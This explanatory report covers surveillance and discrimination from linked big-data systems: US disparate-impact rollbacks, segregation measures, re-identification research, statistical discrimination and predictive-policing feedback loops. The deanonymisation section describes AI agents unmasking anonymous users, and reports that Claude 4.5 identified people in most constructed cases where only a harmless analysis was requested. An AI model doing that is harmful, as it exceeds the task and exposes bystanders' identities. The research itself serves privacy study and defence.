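# Surveillance, discrimination and segregation from centralised big-data systems: the evidence

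## What centralised data systems are and what they are said to cause

In a centralised data system, one organisation holds records on many people from several sources, or users can search such records through one interface even if the records are stored in different places. Credit bureaus, advertising platforms, population registers and welfare departments run such systems and use them to decide who gets a loan, which advertisement a person sees, or whose benefit claim an official checks again.

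Critics blame these systems for surveillance, meaning the systematic collection and use of information about people to monitor, influence or manage them. People who think they are being watched may give up lawful behaviour (a chilling effect), or stay away from hospitals, banks and schools because these keep records (system avoidance). Critics also blame the systems for discrimination against racial and other protected groups, and for segregation, the separation of groups across neighbourhoods and in daily life. Defenders answer that decisions about loans, flats and benefits were often prejudiced before anyone had good records. A lender who can see an applicant's payment history has less reason to judge the applicant by their group's average, which economists call statistical discrimination.

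### One person's records, step by step

Up to five steps separate a record from its consequences: collection, linkage, inference, scoring and decision. In an invented example, a woman rents a flat, works night shifts, has two children and wants a car loan.

Companies collect a lot of data about a person. A social media platform logs their searches, clicks and phone location. A supermarket uses a loyalty card to log what they buy. Their bank and phone company report each month to a credit bureau, which keeps files on how people repay debts.

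Record linkage joins records about the same person from different sources. Data brokers are companies that buy, combine and resell personal data. They can match a person's loyalty card to their phone through an email address or an advertising identifier. Credit bureaus match records by name, date of birth and address. If two women share a name and date of birth, a bureau may put one woman's unpaid debts in the other's file, and the error will carry into every later step.

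Inference means guessing something that nobody recorded. A phone that is at a warehouse every night suggests shift work, buying nappies suggests a baby, and a surname together with a postcode suggests an ethnic group. Scoring turns facts and guesses into a number or class that ranks a person against others, for instance by their estimated chance of missing a payment. According to *The ‘golden view’* (Dencik, Redden and colleagues, 2019), scores may be based partly on people's mobile phone use and the creditworthiness of their friends on social media. The decision is what somebody then does with the score. One lender may turn a person down for missing its cut-off, while another may see the same score and lend at a higher rate.

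Data brokers' marketing profiles are mostly separate from credit bureaus' files. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute their credit files and limits who may buy them, while marketing profiles largely fall outside that law. Evidence about targeted advertising therefore cannot be applied to credit scores without further argument.

When the state runs the system, she has less choice about the first step. If there is a population register, the law requires her to report her name, date of birth, address and household, and officials file these under a personal number. When she claims help with her rent, the benefits office opens a file on her income and her children. A biometric identity system adds fingerprints or iris scans, which tie the number to her body. Every office can use the same number, so linking records is easy, and the benefits office can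 compare her claim with tax records and the register. If the records show a second adult at her address, an analyst may infer that she has an undeclared partner. A risk score classes the claim as low, medium or high risk, and an official pays it, asks for more documents or stops it.

Some state systems can deny people a service without inferring anything about them or scoring them. If the fingerprint reader at a food ration shop fails to match a woman's finger to her identity number, she may go home without food.

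Company and state data systems also overlap, as British local government shows. Dencik and colleagues sent 423 freedom-of-information requests to local authorities and their partner agencies, and had received 328 replies at the time of writing. From these they identified 53 councils that used predictive analytics. They use the term "citizen scoring" for sorting residents, and sometimes rating or ranking them, from interoperable data sets to allocate services. Nineteen of the councils named a version of Risk Based Verification, software that grades benefit claims by risk so that staff check the riskier ones more closely. Six of the nineteen named the credit bureau CallCredit, now part of TransUnion, as the supplier. Four councils used Mosaic, the credit bureau Experian's system for classifying households by neighbourhood and lifestyle.

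The list behind the figure of 53 includes tools that do not score residents, such as Bournemouth's programs for modelling roundabouts and controlling traffic lights, and Birmingham's general charting tool. Dencik and colleagues warn that much predictive analytics never leads to citizen scoring. But 95 requests had produced no usable reply, so the list probably also misses some systems that score residents.

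### What "centralised" means

This report counts separately stored but linked databases as centralised, because what an official or employee can look up matters more than where the data is stored. If a caseworker can type in one number and see a person's tax return, hospital bill and address, it makes little difference to that person that three agencies keep the records on separate servers. Much of Estonia's government uses linked databases. Each agency keeps its own, and an exchange layer called X-Road lets authorised bodies query the others.

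Storing records separately still offers some protection, because a thief who breaks into one agency gets only that agency's records, and each agency can log or refuse a query. How much the power to refuse protects people depends on whether agencies ever use it. Links between agencies' records also differ in what they produce. A statistics office may join two files once, remove the names and publish averages, while a fraud unit may keep a permanent link that produces a list of named people to visit.

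Since 2025 the US federal government has been trying to turn separate records into a system of this kind. Agencies had long kept tax, health, benefit and immigration records apart, partly because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how they share personal records with each other. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". It told agency heads to give designated officials access to all unclassified records, and to share and consolidate those records across agencies. Its stated aim was to find waste, fraud and abuse. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit Trump had created that January, sought access to the systems of dozens of agencies. *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* (Guariglia and Trujillo, 2025) cites a press report that by April DOGE had obtained hundreds of pieces of personal information about people in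 the country, from tax and health details to computer addresses.

Guariglia and Trujillo write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with a related lawsuit against the government, and they present one side's account. They give three reasons why the records were kept apart: privacy, the danger that one branch of government will use another's data to punish or harass people, and public trust in the institutions that ask for the data.

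This drive required little new data collection, since the tax returns and health claims already existed. It linked existing records and changed who could see them. An immigration officer with access to tax files can find a person's address and go there, while comparing death records with pension payments lets auditors stop pensions to people who have died. The systems enlarged by the drive include SAVE, the federal database for checking citizenship.

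### Where the claims come from

Most of the claims are older than the systems they are now applied to. In 1988 Roger Clarke, an Australian scholar of information systems, wrote about "dataveillance", monitoring people through their records, which costs far less than following them. He distinguished monitoring a known suspect from mass dataveillance, in which an organisation searches everybody's records for possible suspects. He also argued that networked databases with a common identifier made a central databank unnecessary.

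In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), the US communication scholar Oscar Gandy described how companies and governments identify people, classify them and assess their worth as customers or citizens. He thought this practice was discriminatory by design, because its purpose is to offer people different options according to their estimated value.

The sociologist David Lyon's edited collection *Surveillance as Social Sorting* (2003) moved the argument further from privacy. Social sorting means using data to classify people so that each class gets different treatment. Lyon argued that these classes affect people's chances in life whether or not anyone exposes a secret. The geographer Stephen Graham applied this idea to cities in a 2005 article on "software-sorted geographies", the source of much of the present claim about segregation. His examples included electronic road tolls, call centres that answer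 valued customers first, and commercial classifications of neighbourhoods.

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that platforms have a financial motive to collect data about people's behaviour. In her account, they gather more than their services need, use the surplus to make predictions, and sell the predictions to firms that want to influence what people do next.

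These writers argue mainly from theory and chosen examples. They propose mechanisms and do not estimate how large the effects are.

### Direct and indirect discrimination, and the US rule change

Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race. An example is a landlord who rejects applicants because they are Black. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, means applying a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification. A landlord who requires a very high credit score may be discriminating indirectly if the requirement excludes far more Black than white applicants and the score does little to predict who will pay the rent.

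Data systems raise questions of indirect discrimination more often than direct, because most of them have no field for race. They do record proxies, which are features such as a postcode that carry information about an unrecorded trait. Whether using a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination can depend on intent. A lender who avoids a postcode in order to avoid its Black residents discriminates directly. If a lender's statistical model picks out the same postcode as a predictor of default, the lender has no such purpose, and only the law on indirect discrimination applies.

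According to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2023), before 2013 every federal appeals court that had ruled on the question allowed claims under the Fair Housing Act of 1968 against neutral practices that harmed a protected group more than others, or that created or deepened segregation. In 2013 HUD issued a rule setting out the test for these claims. The claimant must show that a practice causes such an effect or predictably will. The landlord or lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest, and the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld claims of this type in *Inclusive Communities*, but added that a statistical gap is not enough unless the claimant can point to the policy that caused it.

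HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete the rule and leave the matter to the courts. It relied on an April 2025 executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision after which courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD also objected that its rules presume unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. This overstates the rules, since HUD explains in the same notice that a practice with a discriminatory effect may still be lawful if it has a sufficient justification.

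In August, HUD (2026) extended the plan to its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers bodies that receive federal money, and made a better argument for it. It argued that a housing authority that fears liability for unequal outcomes has to examine those outcomes by race, and may then adjust its rules until the outcomes are equal, which is itself treatment by race. This matters for data systems because nobody can test whether a score acts as a proxy for race without some information about race. But examining outcomes does not force anyone into quotas. A lender that finds a gap can look for a predictor that works equally well and produces a smaller gap, which is the subject of the third part of the 2013 test.

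Comments on the August text closed on 9 October (Williams, 2026, *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency’s Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations*), and there was no news of a final HUD rule by early December 2026. Even a final rule would leave the Fair Housing Act and the 2015 ruling in place, so tenants and borrowers could still sue, but they would lose the common test and probably HUD's help. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that one of the few remaining routes for people at risk of losing their homes may narrow. The loss would be greater under Title VI, because since a 2001 Supreme Court decision private plaintiffs can sue under that statute only over intentional discrimination, and enforcement against unintended effects has been left to the agencies.

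Other agencies have already rolled back disparate-impact rules, as HUD has proposed to do. The Justice Department changed its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its own (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a final rule from the health department.

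The main change for credit scores came in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, and briefing in one court challenge to it runs into January 2027, as Consumer Finance Monitor reported. Two organisations filed another suit on 29 October. According to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, which had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping their branches and marketing out of Black neighbourhoods.

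The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgage lenders, because it covers the financing of homes, but it doesn't apply to the woman's car lender. State law may fill part of the gap. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending and other fields. Smith (2026) welcomes their guidance in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

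### Two measures of segregation

Residential segregation is the uneven spread of social groups across neighbourhoods. Researchers most often measure it with the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |a_i/A − b_i/B|

a_i is the number of people from group A who live in neighbourhood i, and A is the group's citywide total; b_i and B are the corresponding numbers for group B. The sum runs over all neighbourhoods. D is 0 if both groups are distributed across neighbourhoods in the same proportions and 1 if they share no neighbourhood. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, and the first holds 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The two differences are |0.8 − 0.2| and |0.2 − 0.8|, which add up to 1.2, so D is half of that, 0.6. This means 60% of group A would have to move to match group B's distribution.

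The more segregated a city is by this index, the better an address works as a proxy for group membership. If a lender refuses everyone from the first neighbourhood, it refuses 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points, without any record of who belongs to which group. In any city, D equals the largest gap in refusal rates that a lender could produce just by blacklisting neighbourhoods.

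D depends on where the boundaries run, since large districts can hide separate streets. It also takes no account of where people go by day. Experienced segregation fills that gap by measuring how unevenly a person's daily contacts are spread across groups, judged from the places that the person visits. For income, Esteban Moro and colleagues divided the population in 2021 into four equal groups from poorest to richest and computed:

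S = (2/3) Σ |share_q − 1/4|

Share_q is the fraction of a person's exposure to others that comes from income group q, with places weighted by the time spent there. S is 0 for someone who meets all four groups equally and 1 for someone who meets only one; the factor 2/3 makes the maximum 1. For example, shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 differ from one quarter by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. These differences add up to 0.4, so S is two thirds of that, or about 0.27. Reversing the order of the shares gives the same result, so S does not show whether a person mostly meets the poor or the rich.

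One measure can change without the other. For example, an app that sends richer and poorer customers to different cafés could raise S for years while D stayed the same because nobody moved house. S is also calculated from mobile phone location records, so researchers who use it depend on the same kind of data collection that the critics object to.

### Two questions for every study

The first question about any study is which step caused the effect. Suppose a welfare office stops more payments to immigrant families than to others after installing a new system. The register may hold less accurate addresses for them, record matching may fail more often on their names, the score may overrate their risk, or officials may treat the same score more harshly when they see an immigrant family's surname. Each cause needs a different remedy, and abolishing the score would help only with the third.

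The effect attributed to a system also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a bank using a credit score refuses 30% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants because of the score. Compared with equal refusal rates, that is a gap of ten percentage points. If the bank's loan officers used to refuse 45% and 20% without the score, the score has cut the gap by more than half. If the bank could have used an equally accurate score with refusal rates of 24% and 20%, it has passed up a fairer option.

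## Technical demonstrations of what linked data reveal

Researchers can test linkage and inference more directly than the other steps. They take records without names, try to work out who the people are or what traits they have, and count how often they are right. In computer science, re-identification means putting a name back on such a record.

### Why a few facts are enough

Suppose a woman lives in a postcode area with 8,000 residents. She shares her postcode, her birth date and her sex with thousands of people, but few, if any, are likely to share all three. If the residents' ages run evenly from 0 to 80, there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, so the expected number of other women in her area with the same birth date is 8,000 ÷ 29,200 ÷ 2, or about 0.14. The chance that there are none is about 87%. Suppose also that a hospital file lists her postcode, birth date, sex and diagnosis,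 but not her name. Someone who has that file and a voter list with her name, address and birth date can probably join the two and learn her diagnosis.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used these three facts in the 1990s to find the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated how sure she could have been. If a randomly chosen person has a given combination of traits with probability p, the chance that a particular person with that combination is the only one in a population of n is:

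ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1)

For Weld this came to 58%. A match can also be right by luck when two or three people share the combination. Allowing for that, Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. The chance would have been 99.8% if the records had also shown that Weld had five children.

Rocher and colleagues built a model that estimates, from a 1% sample, whether a record is unique in the whole population. They tested it on 210 populations built from census and survey files. When the model put the probability above 95%, it was wrong about 7% of the time. The test addressed an objection raised by some privacy specialists and companies. They argue that published files usually cover only a sample of the population, so a record that fits one person may belong to somebody else who fits equally well. Rocher and colleagues also estimated that 15 demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98%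 of Americans, although they did the calculation for Massachusetts. A data broker or a government with linked databases may know that many facts about a person, though few neighbours would.

Places and times can identify people in the same way. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) analysed fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which showed each phone's location by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. The researchers counted unique trails and did not name anybody. Naming the person behind a trail requires a few points from another source, such as location-tagged social media posts.

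*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested critics' argument that location trails look unique only because the files are small. One critic, Khaled El Emam, had estimated that four known points would single out only 1% of people in a file of about 20 million. The study used three months of records on a million people. When the file grew from 100,000 people to the full million, the share that three points singled out fell only from 98% to 93%. Within the same million, two points singled out 69% and four points 98%, so linking one more fact to a person can raise their risk of being identified by more than a tenfold increase in file size lowers it.

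Farzanehfar and colleagues had to use a model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. Without the model, they could establish only that four points would single out at least 22%, and five points at least 87%. El Emam's method did badly where they could check it. It predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the measured figure was about 70%.

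### Matching anonymous accounts to names

These older methods needed tidy tables of dates, ratings or coordinates, but language models can work from ordinary writing, which is most of what people leave online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' profiles, then asked an AI agent (a language model that can search the web by itself) to identify each person, a task that might take a human investigator hours. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

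People who publish their real names are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent found between 25% and 52% of the users, and up to 28% of its answers were wrong. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine and misidentified two. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, and they say nobody can fully verify the accuracy.

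In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, their system found 45% of the owners, while an adapted version of the older statistical method found 0.1%. Success depended heavily on how much people had written. The team also split Reddit users' film comments into two profiles and tried to rejoin them, accepting one wrong answer in ten. They succeeded for 3% of users who mentioned only one film in both halves and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

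In these larger tests everyone had a match to find, which is rarely true when an agency searches for someone. The share of answers that are right depends on this:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of the people searched for who are in the pool. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share whom it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of absent people whom it matches to somebody. In an invented example, T is 50% and M and F are both 1%. If everyone is in the pool (π = 100%), 98% of the system's matches are right. If only one person in a hundred is (π = 1%), two-thirds of its matches are to the wrong person. A stricter threshold reduces these errors, but the system then finds fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that when only one search in 10,000 has a match, their method could still find about 9% of the people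 with a match, at 90% precision. They warn that estimates for such rare matches vary a lot.

The gain over older methods also depends on the model and on how little the searcher knows. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Each model saw a few of a person's ratings, with some stars and dates altered, and had to pick that person's record out of 1,000. From two ratings, GPT-5 found 79% and Claude 4.5 found 53%, against 56% to 60% for the older method. From eight ratings, all of them found at least 97%. In the easier cases, the main change is that nobody has to design a method for each new file. The team also gave an agent 40 search histories from a 2006 AOL release, and it identified ten people. But the researchers had chosen histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places,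 jobs or interests, so one in four is not the rate for ordinary users.

Ko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of 20 constructed cases, even when the user had asked only for a harmless analysis. Telling the model to protect privacy suppressed this, but it then did the requested work less well.

### Guessing traits

Lermen and colleagues also cite a system by Du and others that extracted personal attributes from anonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. That accuracy means little without a baseline, because guessing "not a veteran" for every American would be right more than nine times in ten. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) compares a system's guesses with weighted random guesses. From several recordings of a speaker, the system inferred binary gender almost perfectly. It did much worse on other traits, but still better than random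 guessing.

Wrong guesses do not reliably protect people, and someone wrongly classed as a bad risk may be treated as one. In the same study, inferred traits made fewer speakers unique than true traits did (31.9% against 38.9%), but they placed more speakers in groups of fewer than five people with the same traits, which the researchers regard as too few for acceptable protection.

Refusing to share data protects a person only partly, because other people's records can help predict where that person goes. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* reports that acquaintances' movements supplied up to 94% of the information that made a person predictable, and that the movements of strangers who arrived at the same places at similar times supplied up to 85%.

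### What agencies buy and search

All these tests measure what linked data can reveal. Evidence of how often agencies use this capability, and against whom, has to come from contracts, leaks and official disclosures, which are patchy.

The best-documented purchases involve phone locations. When an app offers advertising space, it may send the phone's location and advertising identifier to many possible bidders, and some companies keep and resell this data. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal government document showing that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought such data to track people's movements over time. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought tools that can follow the phones in a whole neighbourhood, and about 70 lawmakers asked for an investigation. The technology blog Techdirt quotes a report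 on a leaked document that lists phone location data and face recognition apps among the tools available across ICE.

Agencies also buy broader files on people and put them into search systems. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) describes records indicating that ICE wants to load data from the broker LexisNexis into a system made by the software company Palantir. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that ICE awarded another surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters in September. These documents show purchases and plans, but not how many people officers looked up or how often a search found the wrong person.

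European agencies buy such data too. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by Thorsten Wetzling from the European policy institute Interface, cites reporters who obtained 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including soldiers. Interface also notes that journalists found Hungarian intelligence services using advertising data. Wetzling surveyed 11 European intelligence regulators and warns that agencies sometimes buy through front companies, according to Interface's *Spy agencies buy bulk data to assess potential targets*. An article on German intelligence law at about:intel argues that buying lets agencies obtain data they presumably could not have collected themselves and avoid a demanding authorisation procedure.

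Journalists have shown that data sold by brokers can be used to identify people. The Committee to Protect Journalists' report *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* describes a free sample that the Belgian newspaper L'Echo got from a US broker. The sample contained about 100 million locations from about a million devices over two weeks in 2025, and the reporters could identify people in it, including a colleague.

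There is less public evidence on how agencies use AI to search pooled records. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, pieces together its account from leaks, procurement requests and public statements. It concludes that intelligence agencies "appear to be using AI" to make sense of large public and private data sets, and that the tools can "likely" map relationships and predict movements. It also cites 2025 press reports that US officials used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. Chinese police have searched pooled records through a dedicated platform in Xinjiang.

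Other accounts describe scenarios. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a surveillance tool that it could use against Americans. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines federal agencies unmasking protest organisers from bought data and planting AI personas in their chat groups. Ball calls this hypothetical, but argues that only policy and budgets now prevent it. In 2013 the US National Security Agency collected more data than it could analyse, and in his view AI removes that limit. The cost figures from Lermen and colleagues support his argument on price, but they do not show that such a system would identify the right people. In a search of a whole city, even a small rate of false matches would implicate many bystanders.

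Official disclosure may narrow the gap between what is documented and what is only a scenario. In September 2026, the US intelligence director's office published its first report on buying commercial data, with figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. Federal law enforcement agencies have published nothing comparable, according to *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026). These include ICE and CBP, whose purchases can lead directly to an arrest.

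### Protections and what they cost

Some kinds of data are harder to match to people than the headline results suggest. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which language models often identified people from Wikipedia text but performed poorly on anonymised court decisions. Another attack predicts visible traits from a face photograph and looks for a genome that fits. According to *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images*, the best-matching genome was seldom the right one, even when the researchers used people's actual traits instead of predicted ones.

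Data holders can also measure the risk of re-identification before they release a file. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes building an artificial population from the file, drawing a sample from that population and calculating how often a match would be correct. The method estimated the risk well, so a hospital could use it to decide which details to make less precise or withhold.

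Making location trails less precise does little to anonymise them. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls with about the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would keep roughly four fifths of its uniqueness. Aggregation works better because it replaces individual trails with counts, such as the number of phones in a district each hour. But a planner can't see from these counts who travels from where to where, and a count of one or two may still expose somebody.

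Random noise can protect small counts. The strictest version is differential privacy, which requires that for any two files differing in one person's record, and any set of possible results R:

P(result from file 1 falls in R) ≤ e^ε × P(result from file 2 falls in R)

With a small ε, the published result looks almost the same whether or not a given person is in the file. For a simple count, adding noise with an average size of 1/ε achieves this. If ε is 0.1, the published number is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a district with 20,000 benefit claimants but makes a count of 12 on one street useless. Each additional table published weakens the protection.

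Noise and aggregation protect people from outsiders who see the published results, but not from an official who can open the original records. Data minimisation, which means collecting and sharing no more than a task needs, also limits what the holder of the data can learn. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) tests this on an AI service that tailors its answers to the user. When the provider's server received the full personal profile, a model could infer the user's attributes every time. When the profile stayed on the user's device, accuracy fell to 58.5%, only 3.5 percentage points more than when the server saw just the question. However, the user's device had to do part of the computing. The drawback for a welfare office is different, because an office that never receives tax records cannot use them to find people who are entitled to help but have not claimed it.

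## Mathematical models and simulations of data-driven sorting

Matching and inference give an organisation more information about a person but don't determine how it will treat them. To study that treatment, economists and computer scientists write down a rule that turns data into decisions, then work out its effects on each group mathematically or by simulating a city. They can prove that a rule leads to unequal treatment under stated assumptions, but finding out how many lenders or police forces fit those assumptions takes evidence from real decisions.

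### Five ways a score can disadvantage a group

Data mining means searching large sets of records for patterns that predict something. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes five ways data mining can disadvantage a protected group. The paper is mainly about hiring, but a car lender that builds a credit score faces the same problems.

The lender must first choose what the score will predict, called the target. "A good customer" is too vague for a computer, so the lender might choose "never paid late". Someone with irregular wages may pay a few days late several times and still repay the whole loan. If irregular wages are more common in one group, this target will make the group look riskier than the target "repaid the loan" would, however accurately the software predicts late payment.

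The training data, the past cases from which the software learns, may contain earlier prejudice. Barocas and Selbst describe St George's, a London medical school whose admissions program copied the choices of earlier selectors, who had marked down women and ethnic minority applicants. The data may also cover some groups poorly. In Boston, the Street Bump app detected potholes through drivers' smartphones, so it could miss potholes in neighbourhoods where fewer people owned smartphones. Wrong outcomes in the training data are hard to notice, because a lender that tests its credit scores against the same wrong outcomes will find the scores accurate.

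The lender also chooses features, the facts about each applicant that go into the score. A crude feature can be right on average but wrong about many individuals. If the lender knows only that people from a poor district default more often, it will refuse the reliable payers there too. The lender could identify them from their payment histories, so in this case the remedy is more data.

Leaving out a feature does not always remove the information in it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that most developers exclude race from their data, but other features can act as proxies for it. Income, for instance, helps predict repayment and also differs between racial groups on average. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) sees no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must track race to be worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

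Finally, a prejudiced lender can do any of these things on purpose and point to the neutral-looking score, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. This is direct discrimination, though it may be hard to prove. They expected US employment law to do little about the unintentional forms, because an employer can defend a practice with unequal results by showing that it predicts performance at work, and data mining is a search for such predictors.

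Their article makes an argument about what can happen and gives a few examples. Many studies have since found racial or gender bias in particular algorithms, and the legal scholar Kim considers it settled that such bias is possible, leaving open which remedy to choose. But we cannot infer from a list of biased algorithms what share of all algorithms are biased, or whether the people they replaced did any better.

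### When better records narrow the gap

The economist Edmund Phelps published a formula in 1972 that supports the defenders of data systems, and Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same theory independently. A lender or employer can't see how reliable or skilled an applicant really is. It therefore combines a personal signal, such as a credit score or test result, with the average of the applicant's group:

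estimate = r × personal signal + (1 − r) × group mean

The weight r measures how reliable the signal is. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, define it as r = V / (V + E), where V is the variance of true quality within the group and E is the variance of the random error in the signal. With no error, r is 1 and the group mean gets no weight.

Suppose two groups have average quality 60 and 50, and one applicant from each scores 70. At r = 0.5, the lender estimates the applicants' quality at 65 and 60. At r = 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1. If a fuller payment history raises r, the lender therefore treats applicants from different groups with the same score more alike.

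A better signal changes who gets a loan, even though the groups' average estimates stay at 60 and 50 whatever r is. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with V = 100 in both groups, and the lender approves everyone with an estimate above 65. At r = 0.5 it approves 24% of the first group and 1.7% of the second. At r = 0.9 it approves 30% and 5.7%. The increase in r more than triples the second group's approval rate, which a defender could cite, but it also widens the gap between the groups from 22 to 24 percentage points, which a critic could cite.

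Aigner and Cain argue that giving different estimates to people with equal scores need not be discrimination in the economic sense, because the score is imprecise and the estimates are right on average for each group. Under US law, however, treating an applicant worse because of race is direct discrimination even if the group average is accurate. Aigner and Cain also doubt that employers would keep believing a false group average, because competitors with better estimates would take their business. That argument does not apply to welfare offices or police forces, which have no competitors.

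The benefit of better records also depends on the signal being equally good for everyone. Suppose credit scores read 10 points too low for one group because the bureaus miss its members' on-time rent payments. A lender that knows this can add the 10 points back, which is why Aigner and Cain regard a constant bias as harmless. If the lender does not know, the bias does more damage the more it trusts the score. Its estimates for that group are too low by r × 10, which is 5 points at r = 0.5 and 9 points at r = 0.9. A lender that knows about the bias but is not allowed to consider race can't make the correction.

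The signal may also be noisier for one group. Suppose both groups average 60, but r is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Applicants who score 80 then get estimates of 78 and 70, while applicants who score 40 get 42 and 50. The noisier signal therefore hurts strong applicants from the second group and helps weak ones. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that a US college admission test predicted grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. A new data system that improves the records of only one group could create a new gap.

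Better records don't reduce discrimination that comes from dislike of a group. In Gary Becker's 1957 theory, employers care directly about which group a worker belongs to, so they may pay two equally productive workers differently (*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, 2022). Arrow also showed how employers' expectations can come true. If employers expect little of a group and reward its training less, its members have less reason to train, and accurate records will then show a real difference that the employers helped to cause. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys the theories that grew from these ideas.

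It is less clear how much real discrimination the formula explains. Aigner and Cain thought it probably explained little of the discrimination in labour markets. In a later review, Lang and Lehmann found that models in which employers judge one group's productivity less accurately can account for wage gaps, but do not address unemployment.

The theory makes predictions that researchers can test. *Discrimination and learning* (Williams, 2015) describes a test by Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret of one prediction, that if employers judge new workers partly by their group, group membership should matter less as employers see more of each worker's performance. The theory also predicts that hiding informative records can widen gaps between groups, and researchers have tested this where laws stopped employers from using such records.

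### Patrols that create their own data

Phelps's formula takes the records as given. In police work, decisions affect later records, because officers find crime only where they go. Predictive policing software can therefore create a feedback loop, since it uses past records to forecast where crime will occur and commanders send patrols there.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with one officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in area A, and each black ball for a crime recorded in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that the officer finds crime at its true rate in both areas. The aim is for each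 area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If two areas have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols, but in the urn model the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B, so that B should get 52.4% of patrols. If the urn contains a red and b black balls, the next ball added is black with probability:

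0.11b / (0.10a + 0.11b)

When a and b are equal, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls, which is the correct share. But adding those balls sends more patrols to B. Once B has 52.4% of all the balls, it supplies 54.8% of the new ones, and its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that eventually every patrol goes to B.

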